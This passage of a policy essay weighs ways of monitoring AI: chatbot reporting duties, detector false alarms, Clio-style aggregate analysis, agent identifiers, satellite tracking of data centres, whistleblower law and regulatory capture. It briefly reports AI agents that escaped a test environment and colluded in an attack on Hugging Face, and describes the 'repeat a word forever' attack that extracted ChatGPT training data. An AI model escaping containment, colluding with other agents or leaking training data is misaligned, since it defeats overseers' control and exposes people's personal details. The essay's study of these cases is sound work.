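Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, objected to the comparison with email because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. An email service delivers a violent message without replying, whereas ChatGPT, according to Mother Jones, complimented a future murderer on her ammunition magazine. This difference is a good reason to hold the company responsible for its model's answers, but a weaker reason to make it report users to the police, because it could change the answers without reporting anyone.

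Transparency alone would not have stopped this attack either. If OpenAI had published its threshold in 2025, critics could have called it too high, but the company would still have applied it to Van Rootselaar. Yearly totals count only the reports a company makes, so they would have missed a case like hers. It would help if companies also published the number of cases in which reviewers recommended calling the police and the company declined.

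The Canadian government has so far taken Geist's side. Its Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to disclose any criteria they have for notifying the police and how often they do so. Geist notes in *Everything All At Once* (2026) that a review after five years would consider whether to make notification compulsory. The bill would also require a chatbot to break off the conversation when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The official record of the bill, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), showed no second-reading debate by late August.

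Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, thinks the bill would lead to mass reporting anyway. In The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that a company can't interrupt dangerous conversations without scanning every conversation. He also argues that fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue would push the company to pass doubtful cases to the police, who might otherwise need a judge's permission to see them. He is right about the scanning, but the reporting is less certain, because the clause on interruptions requires the company to send the user to a crisis service and doesn't mention sending the conversation to anybody.

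### Why most alarms would be false

Any duty to report would face the problem that people who plan serious violence are very rare, so even an excellent detector would mostly flag people who are not planning any. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence, and that a detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 planners along with about 1.2 million other users.

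The detector finds 990 of the 1,000 planners. It also flags 0.1% of the other 1,199,999,000 users, or about 1.2 million people. A company that reported every flagged user to the police would report roughly 1,200 harmless people for every dangerous one.

A second stage of review changes this a great deal. Reading 1.2 million conversations at ten minutes each takes 200,000 hours, or about 110 people working full time for a year, which a large company could afford. The table shows two hypothetical teams of reviewers. The lenient team refers 90% of the real planners it reviews and 1% of the others. The strict team requires clearer evidence, so it refers 50% of the real planners and 0.1% of the others.

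| Who decides | Planners reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 990 | about 1,200,000 | 0.08% |
| Detector, then lenient reviewers | 891 | about 12,000 | 7% |
| Detector, then strict reviewers | 495 | about 1,200 | 29% |

The strict team reports almost 11,000 fewer innocent people to the police than the lenient team, but it misses 396 more planners. OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 was strict, and Van Rootselaar was among those it missed. The new criteria are more lenient, but nobody outside the company knows by how much, because OpenAI has not published its error rates.

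Real reviewers may do worse than either team, since they see the same words that misled the software. Fazl Barez, a safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist plotting a murder from someone planning one, according to TechCentral.ie. He would look for patterns over many sessions. That should reduce errors, but it would be more intrusive because the company would have to keep longer records and study them more closely.

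Some people would be wrongly flagged more often than others. The White Hatter, a Canadian group that teaches internet safety, cites OpenAI's figure that about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency. That is 0.07%, close to the false-flag rate in the illustration. Some of those users will write things that look like threats, and they may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect to be reported to the police. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, says biased training data could also lead the software to flag minority groups more often.

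Companies have made such mistakes before. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, recalls in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that automated searches for child abuse images flagged parents who had photographed their children in the bath.

### Less intrusive designs

One way to avoid accusing individuals is to study use in bulk. Anthropic described a system called Clio in December 2024 that does this in four steps:

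1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the system drops groups with too few users.
4. Analysts browse the groups without reading the conversations.

Clio is well suited to detecting misuse that many accounts share. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules. It can also reveal kinds of misuse that nobody has built a classifier for. Anthropic has since used the method in its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with its models.

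A lone attacker would not show up, because the system is meant to hide individuals. Google researchers gave this protection a mathematical guarantee in *Urania* (2025), using differential privacy. In its simplest form, differential privacy ensures that adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any report by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. If such a report had a one-in-a-million chance of warning of a school shooting when nobody had discussed one, a single conversation about a real plan could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. A government could learn from this kind of analysis that questions about explosives had doubled, but not who was asking.

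Another approach is to check identity only for unusually dangerous uses. Anyone could use the chatbot for ordinary purposes without identification, but someone who wanted detailed help with dangerous viruses, for instance, would have to show that they worked at a recognised laboratory. OpenAI already asks organisations for official identification before they can use some of its advanced models through its programming interface.

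The software would still misjudge some requests, but people wrongly flagged would be asked for identification or refused an answer, which is much milder than a police visit. The checks would deter some people and leave a record of who had access. They would not catch a qualified scientist with bad intentions, and they would have done little about Tumbler Ridge, because a great many people ask about guns and using one does not require a laboratory.

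Agents need a different kind of check, because a website that receives a request often can't tell whether an agent sent it, or whose agent it was. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), proposed giving agents identifiers. An identifier could be a signed code that is sent with each request and can be traced to the company or person responsible. The website could record the code without needing to know who that is, and investigators could ask the issuer if something went wrong.

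With such a code, Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents had broken in. But agents that had escaped a test environment might also have sent requests without one. To prevent that, the code would have to be added by network equipment around the agents that they couldn't control. Identifiers help people find out afterwards who was responsible for a harmful act, but they don't detect one in advance. An owner who expects to be found may still take more care.

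None of these methods covers a model that somebody has downloaded and runs on their own computer, where no company keeps a log or asks for identification. That person can also run an agent without an identifier. Websites could refuse agents that lack one, but they would first have to tell those agents from human visitors, perhaps by making people identify themselves too. Strict monitoring of commercial services would give a careful attacker a reason to switch to a downloaded model, and would still record the conversations of everyone who stayed.

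## The case for watching by the public

Most of the monitoring described so far would send information one way. Chatbot companies can read their users' conversations, but users can't see how the reviewers reach a decision. Developers send summaries of their internal risks to a California office that keeps them confidential. The American writer and physicist David Brin has argued since the 1990s that a free society should worry less about how much surveillance there is than about who can do it. His principle, reciprocal transparency, is that anyone under surveillance must be able to watch the watchers.

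### Two cities

*The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of Brin's *The Transparent Society*, describes two imaginary cities with cameras on every lamp post and hardly any street crime. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, anyone can view any camera, including those in the police control room, and an officer arresting a shoplifter knows that strangers may be watching. Homes stay private in the second city.

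Brin doesn't think a city without cameras is a realistic option. Cameras were already getting smaller and cheaper when he wrote, and the price of disguised models had fallen from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997. He expected privacy laws to restrain ordinary people, while the rich, the police and the technically skilled kept their equipment. If surveillance can't be stopped, the remaining question is who gets to use it.

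If he had to choose between accountability and privacy, he would choose accountability, because people must be able to hold the powerful to account to stay free, and free people can demand some privacy. He hopes people can have both, and gives the example of a restaurant. Diners rarely stare at each other, partly because somebody would notice. If there were paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole in one and watch undetected.

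His premise fits AI less well than his conclusion does. Cheap cameras spread without anyone's permission, but nobody can use one to observe a training run. The companies can already see their own work and much of their customers', but somebody would have to build a way for the public to watch.

### Schneier's objection

In *Privacy and Power*, a 2008 essay for Wired, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that mutual disclosure works only between equals. A police officer who learns your name can search databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list, but learning the officer's name gives you no comparable power.

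Schneier suggests thinking of existing power as an exponent applied to information, so an equal exchange of information can widen the gap between two parties. To use arbitrary numbers, if both go from two units of information to three, the party with an exponent of 1 gains one unit of power, while the party with an exponent of 3 goes from 8 units to 27, a gain of 19.

He concludes that forcing governments to be open is generally good and forcing ordinary people to be open is generally bad. One of his examples is Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old murder suspect who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the recording came out, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

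Brin replies in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that secrecy makes unequal power worse, since the powerful also gain most from secrets. His remedy is to set elites against one another, as when regulators confront companies, and to let citizens pool their influence in campaigning organisations. He also asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to watch, and suspects that the powerful would decide and exempt themselves.

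That last question is easier to answer for AI than for society at large. A spending threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would identify a handful of developers without exposing anyone else. Schneier's rule and Brin's would then both support letting the public see into the companies, though they differ on how to treat users. Publishing everyone's chat logs would be reciprocal in a sense, but the companies would still be far better than the public at exploiting them.

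In *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, Brin accepts that a public able to see everything might oppress its own minorities, and he relies on a culture that despises nosiness to prevent this. He responds to the fear behind Bostrom's panopticon, that small groups could do enormous damage, by arguing that centralised states are bad at noticing their own errors and that most error detection happens between equals. This argument is persuasive for mistakes that a society survives and can learn from, but much less so for a germ that kills billions in a single release.

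### AI systems that inform on each other

Brin set out his proposal for AI in 2023, in Wired's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He thinks most people picture AI either as the property of a few giant institutions, or as a swarm of endless copies, or as one all-powerful machine, and that each of these would end badly. He also expects AI systems to become too fast for human regulators, so that only other AI systems could catch one that was cheating. He would have them compete to do it, as opposing lawyers compete in court:

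1. Every AI system above some level of ability has a registered identity, tied to a record in one particular piece of hardware. Brin calls this a "Soul Kernel". The system can do most of its work elsewhere.
2. Customers and rival systems can query the record, and refuse to deal with a system that has none.
3. A system that exposes another's bad behaviour earns a reward, such as more memory or processing power.
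4. The accused system faces some kind of due process, and may lose its registration.

Less capable systems would need a registered one to vouch for them. The scheme resembles the agent identifiers that Alan Chan and colleagues proposed, but Brin wants the machines to do the policing. He ties identity to hardware because he thinks clever enough systems could forge a code.

The scheme fails if the rivals collude. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together. This suggests that separate agents don't become rivals by default, though it didn't test Brin's idea, because nobody had offered the agents a reward for informing on each other. People who can't follow what the systems are doing would also struggle to tell an honest accusation from one made up for the reward.

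In 2023, Brin declined to design the court. He ended the Wired article by admitting that he didn't know whether his approach would work. His 2026 book *AIlien Minds* proposes "disputation arenas", adversarial proceedings modelled on courtrooms and scientific peer review, according to an AI-written critique that he posted and called accurate in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds*. Until somebody builds such a system, people have to watch AI themselves.

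### Counting fans from orbit

Epoch AI's satellite work is the most developed example of monitoring by outsiders. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its directory of data centres grew from 13 American sites at launch to 86 sites in several countries by September 2026. Researchers learn of new sites from sources such as news stories, company announcements and other databases. If they have only a rough location, such as a county, they sometimes search satellite images of the area for cleared land and for buildings like the company's buildings elsewhere.

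To estimate a site's power use, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The formula is:

power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment

At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit gives almost the same figure. The method can also produce large errors. Epoch mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and first estimated its capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for a building of that size.

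A satellite image cast doubt on Elon Musk's claims about the size of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by his company SpaceXAI. In January 2026 Musk announced that it was the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. The image, published by Epoch AI, showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, as 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site at 490 megawatts in April and 946 in June, and projects that it won't reach 1.5 gigawatts before 2027.

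Some of those numbers are less independent than they look, because Epoch's current figures for the site draw on a stock-market filing in which SpaceX later disclosed the number of chips and their power use. The cooling equipment alone suggested about 850 megawatts in June, roughly 10% below the figure based on the filing, which is still close for an estimate made from photographs.

The same photographs could not show who was using the chips. Epoch lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) says that Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, the older site. According to the data company Cleanview, aerial photographs did reveal 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, which was originally permitted for 15.

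Satellites can also observe sites in countries that would never admit a volunteer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Researchers treat the coloured blur that turning fans leave in an image, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside as signs that a building is running. They estimate the site's power at 170 megawatts and its computing capacity at about 7% of Colossus 2's. Given Epoch's usual margin of error, the real power figure is probably between 121 and 238 megawatts. One building was not fully running on 5 March and was running on 12 May, so its start date is known only to within about two months.

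Other experts can only partly check this work. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images. Rival analysts also disagree. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch ranked an Amazon site in Indiana first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, so a company trying to hide its chips could copy the design, at least until the chips ran too hot for it.

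### Collecting incidents

Incident databases give the public information about harm that is hard to get from observing buildings. They collect reports of AI systems causing damage or nearly doing so. The AI Incident Database has been open to the public since 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors check it and group it with others about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar monitor that uses software to search the news.

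Databases of this kind are better at showing that a type of event keeps happening than at uncovering it, since a journalist has usually done so already. When two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, it looked like an isolated case. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin began listing court decisions that dealt with material invented by AI, and by the end of 2025 he had several hundred from many countries.

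His list includes only the cases in which a judge noticed a fake citation and wrote about it. Nobody knows how many others got through, and the count could rise because mistakes are becoming more common or because judges are becoming more suspicious. General databases are also limited by which events the press finds interesting, and in which languages.

The databases also can't include anything a company keeps to itself. No database could have listed OpenAI's decision not to call the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar until it became public after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

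### Testing what the companies sell

Outsiders can look for faults in a model once it is on sale. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. With about $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages.

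The researchers confirmed a passage by finding it in a large collection of web text, so they must have missed any that came from elsewhere. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor. This is much what Brin means by setting elites against one another, but the rivalry is also a reason to double-check the findings.

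Released weights make such tests easier because researchers can examine the model on their own machines without anyone's permission. A developer that sells only online access can change the model between tests or close the tester's account.

The public cannot run either kind of test on a model before its release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. A few invited experts had tested it by then, but everyone else learned from the company's own documents that it had existed for seven months. Other outside testers could not have examined it during that time, however good their methods, because they had no access to it.

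### Keeping track of promises

A company's promises are public even when its models aren't. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. The average score was about half the available points overall, but only 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

The scores measure what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it would get zero, while one with poor security that disclosed a lot might score well. Publishing every security detail would raise a company's score but also help thieves. The scores are therefore good evidence that the public couldn't tell whether companies were keeping their word, but weak evidence that companies were breaking it.

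Outsiders can't check some promises at all. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. A tracker could record that promise but couldn't see how the company allocated its chips. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything like that share.

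### Reporters and insiders

Journalists can learn what happens inside a company if someone there will talk to them. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI had told its employees and board about the breach in April 2023 but not the public. Reporters can also work from records, as Bloomberg did when it used Malaysian customs data to question Nvidia's account of its sales to Megaspeed.

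The press can be slow, though. The public learned of the OpenAI break-in more than a year after it happened. Readers usually can't judge an anonymous source, who may hold a grudge or know only part of the story. And some facts exist only in a company's logs. It was OpenAI, not reporters, that worked out whose agents had attacked Hugging Face and announced it.

All this makes insiders valuable and gives companies a motive to keep them quiet. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story appeared. The following month a group of current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes,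 but that many of the dangers they worried about did not involve breaking the law.

SB 53, the California law, partly addresses this. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. These provisions don't protect an engineer in another department or a safety researcher who calls a newspaper. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect a wider range of workers, including contractors.

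The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects some people who go public. They must normally have reported the problem to an authority first and received no proper response, unless the danger to the public is imminent. The directive applies only to breaches of law, so a worker with a well-founded fear about something legal is unprotected, as the letter's signatories were.

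Legal protection doesn't guarantee that employees will speak out. According to the lawsuits, the two OpenAI employees who wanted to alert the police about Van Rootselaar raised it with their superiors and were overruled. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that either of them warned anyone outside the company. A reviewer who did so on a hunch would have exposed a teenager's private conversations, and most such hunches would be wrong.

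### Safe harbours and published summaries

Testers also have legal worries, because someone probing a model's safeguards behaves much like an attacker and the usual terms of service forbid both. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two kinds of safe harbour. The legal one would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report faults responsibly. The technical one would stop companies from suspending those researchers' accounts, or at least give the researchers an independent appeal.

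A safe harbour for AI testers has a precedent in computer security. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. An AI company's promise not to act against testers is weaker, because the company can withdraw it. Somebody also has to separate researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. And a safe harbour protects only the access a tester already has, so it would not have given anyone access to GPT-4 in 2022, before its release.

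More openness can also do damage. Criminals can use a published method for defeating a safeguard until the company fixes the fault, and some faults have no quick fix. A map of data centres with their substations is useful to a saboteur. Nasr and colleagues dealt with the first problem by delaying publication. Epoch can point out that much of its material comes from permits and images that a determined attacker could obtain anyway, though the directory saves the attacker some effort.

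The public's best hope of learning what happens inside a company may be a summary of reports that officials receive in confidence. American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots and controllers report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes many of the accounts, so that airlines and passengers can learn from events no outsider witnessed. The annual summary of incidents under SB 53 is similar but gives only totals and general information.

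Anonymity is harder to arrange in AI than in aviation, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but perhaps ten frontier developers. A detailed account would often identify the company even without naming it. To protect the company, California would have to publish so little that the public learned little from it; to inform the public, it would have to accept that readers will guess the name. Publishing a full account a year later would ease this conflict. The developer's technology would have moved on, so the account would reveal fewer of its current secrets, and outsiders could still check whether officials had acted on what they were told.

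## The case against: monitoring that outgrows its purpose

Most proposals so far would limit what monitors may look at and what they may do with the results. Critics doubt that such limits would hold, and they make four arguments. The first is function creep, the use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. The second is that whoever inspects and licenses AI would gain power over a technology that nearly everyone will use. The third is that established companies might turn the rules against their rivals, and the fourth is that people who think someone is watching might give up lawful research and speech.

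### The telephone records

Soon after the September 2001 attacks, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, though not what anyone said. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, investigated the programme, and its chairman reported the findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014).

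Before an analyst could search the records, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable suspicion linking a phone number to terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number in contact with that one, every number in contact with those, and the contacts of those in turn. If each number had been in contact with 100 others, a single suspicious number would lead to about a million. After a secret court approved automatic searches in 2012, the NSA stored the results in a separate database, which analysts could search without showing suspicion again.

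The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board also found that the programme largely duplicated what the FBI was already doing, which weakens the defence that plots are rare and seven years is a short trial.

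The findings on function creep are mixed. The board saw no sign that officials had used the records for anything except counterterrorism, and it blamed their breaches of the rules on the size and complexity of the system. But the government had stretched the law it relied on. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation, and the government used it to have a different agency collect nearly everyone's telephone records every day, with no particular investigation in view. The secret court first approved this in 2006, but no judge wrote an opinion explaining why the programme was legal until August 2013, twelve weeks after the leak. The board concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

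This suggests that the danger for AI is more likely to come from a government quietly reinterpreting what it may collect than from a rogue official reading the files. A law that let an agency obtain chat logs "relevant" to a planned attack could be reinterpreted in the same way.

### What banks report

Bank reports are a closer parallel to the reports that AI companies might have to make about incidents or users. American banks must send the Treasury a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction involves a crime, and must separately report cash transactions above $10,000. The Treasury received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

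Nobody has a good count of how many suspicious activity reports are useful. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks for a 2018 study. In one year, the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports. At the median bank, investigators followed up on 4% of the reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to a question from investigators. However, the banks want lighter duties, and the figure leaves out investigators who search the Treasury's database without contacting the bank. Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators have said that the main suspect in more than 80% of their cases appears in some report filed under the law that requires suspicious activity reports, but that doesn't show that the reports made a difference to those cases.

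Banks file so many reports because they risk heavy penalties for missing a suspicious transaction and almost nothing for reporting an innocent one. The heavy fines in the AI Incident Reporting Act would push developers to over-report too. There are so few frontier developers that an agency could probably still read every report. But a similar penalty for failing to refer dangerous chatbot users could produce millions of reports, most of them about harmless people.

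Bank reporting also expanded openly. Congress passed the original law in 1970 to help with tax and criminal cases, and after the 2001 attacks it added counterterrorism intelligence to the law's purposes. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions, set in the 1970s, stayed the same for half a century while inflation pushed more ordinary payments above it.

The reach of a compute threshold could grow in the same way. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall from about $70 million in 2024 to about $4.4 million by 2034. A rule that legislators wrote for a few giant companies would then cover many small ones without any vote to extend it.

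### Inspectors who kept to their subject

Nuclear inspection has a better record of keeping to its purpose. The IAEA has checked declared nuclear material for decades without becoming a general police force for science. Its remit did grow after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency adopted an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places, but it applies only in states that accept it.

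The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants, gained the power in 2018 to name those responsible for chemical attacks. Its members approved this in an open vote, 82 to 24.

Two things seem to have made the difference. The information is hard to reuse, since a measurement of enriched uranium reveals nothing about anyone's politics or health. The inspected states also had a say in any change. Iraq had no such say in the 1990s, because the United Nations had imposed inspections on it after its defeat. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the UN inspection team to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

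Telephone customers had neither protection. Their records revealed a great deal about them, and they could not object to a change they hadn't heard of.

By this comparison, counting chips under a treaty between the United States and China is one of the safer forms of monitoring, because the data are mostly about hardware and either country could withdraw. Monitoring named researchers under the same treaty is much less safe. AI companies can't opt out of their own country's laws, but they can sue and lobby. Chatbot users are the most exposed, since their logs can reveal almost anything about them, they can't tell who is reading, and the logs can end up in court, as in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

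### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Critics cite a 2026 dispute as a sign of what a government might want from AI once it has the means. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon sought to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and said its contracts had never included either use. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the Pentagon argued the restrictions were unnecessary because laws or military policies already covered both uses. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

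The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Dario Amodei refused, though according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. In March the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Officials had normally kept this label for foreign opponents. It lets the government bar its contractors from using a company's products on government work.

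On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the designations was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court traced the designation to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's public statements. The court also held that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm if it was able to "manipulate" its software. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely, although the administration urged the court in November to refuse.

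None of this shows that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance of Americans. Someone who dislikes surveillance could still think that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the military uses a product. The difficulty is that "lawful" use can include a lot. American agencies have bought people's location records from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could make it practical to analyse such records for a whole population. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, blames Congress for failing to pass privacy laws. Without those laws, the public depends on what a few officials and a company agree in private.

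The foundation objects to using AI to watch people. Its objection would apply to Bostrom's panopticon and to any scheme that gave an agency routine access to chat logs, but not to a chip register or a safety audit.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, concludes from the dispute that the government has far more leverage over AI companies than people had realised. For instance, it controls permits for the new power stations that data centres need. The Pentagon used procurement law, not anything it had learned from an inspection, but monitoring could add to the government's leverage. An official who could delay a model's release or order another audit would have one more way to punish a company that refused a request.

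### Power over a general-purpose technology

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made an early version of the argument about power. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to develop them. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who demands such a guarantee would have to keep the full model from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as a chatbot. The company's staff would still have the full model and could modify it and use it to build a better one.

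If AI became as powerful as some developers expect, the gap between insiders and everyone else would be enormous. People who wanted power would try to steal the weights or get jobs at the companies or the licensing board. Howard thought such a board could become the most powerful group in the world. His argument applied only if AI turned out to be very important. If progress stalled, he thought, the rules would be unnecessary but tolerable.

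This is a good argument against letting a small group of officials decide who may have advanced AI. It's weaker against a duty to report, which takes nothing away from the public and gives outsiders a little information about what insiders have. The cost of chips also concentrates power, and would continue to do so if governments stopped monitoring the few companies that own most of the chips.

Howard would regulate how people use AI but not how they develop it, arguing that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. Companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and the authorities would secure equipment such as machines that print DNA. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to fit into this scheme because it began in a test of an unreleased model. If a test counts as use, then regulating use includes watching what developers do internally, which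 was much of the purpose of monitoring companies. Howard also thought in 2023 that there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that few people who had followed the events of 2026 would want to rely on, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%.

Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies by their spending. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he shares the worry about power but not the confidence about how much time there is. He gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic declined to release generally because it was so good at hacking, and concludes that leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work.

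Even so, he rejects a licensing body like the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before Americans can buy them. He argues that AI creates too wide a range of risks for a single body to judge, and that both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on it. He wants companies to be open about the gravest risks, government testing to get more funding, and private organisations to be allowed to verify companies' safety claims.

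Ball therefore accepts much monitoring but objects to a general power to refuse permission. Governments may find it hard to monitor without also acquiring that power. Executive Order 14409 set up early government access to new models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing". Within a month, Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had produced a licensing system anyway, and that not even the officials knew what a company had to do to pass. The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually on the other side of American politics, also describes the arrangement as equivalent to licensing.

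If they are right, this is very fast function creep, although the government took Anthropic's models offline under export-control law and might have done so without the order. Ball's alternative also has a problem, because a private verifier who discovers that a model is about to cause a disaster needs someone with the authority to stop it, and that authority is part of the power he worries about.

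### Capture by the largest firms

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. A regulator can do this by imposing costs that large firms can bear and small ones can't. Suppose an annual audit, including the staff to prepare for it, costs $5 million. That is 0.5% of the budget for a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI, but 25% for one that spends $20 million. Howard adds that a licence would force a newcomer to ask permission before building anything as good as the leaders' models.

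Spending thresholds largely deal with the problem of cost. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits only for companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so our hypothetical audit would cost them at most about 1.5% of their average yearly AI spending. Such rules burden the leading companies and spare their challengers, whereas requiring a licence for every capable model would favour the leaders.

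Thresholds do not reduce regulators' dependence on the companies they monitor. Regulators need people who understand frontier AI, most of whom work for those companies, and an official who hopes to join one later has a reason to be lenient. Howard quotes Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy specialist, who imagines the head of a bank telling Congress that finance is too complicated for lawmakers and that banks should write their own rules. Nobody would take the banker seriously, but people listen when AI executives say something similar.

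The small number of developers makes this worse. Under a scheme like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, a supervisor would spend years dealing with the same few companies.

Chip monitoring also risks outgrowing its purpose. It relies partly on Nvidia to check on its own customers, and Nvidia could learn commercially useful things about them in the process.

A large company's support for regulation, which critics sometimes treat as evidence of capture, is poor evidence either way, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology would also support audits, as OpenAI does. The details of a bill are better evidence. A clause that stops states from passing stronger laws, like the one in the original FRONTIER Act, helps the largest companies whatever their motives.

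### Research, speech and open models

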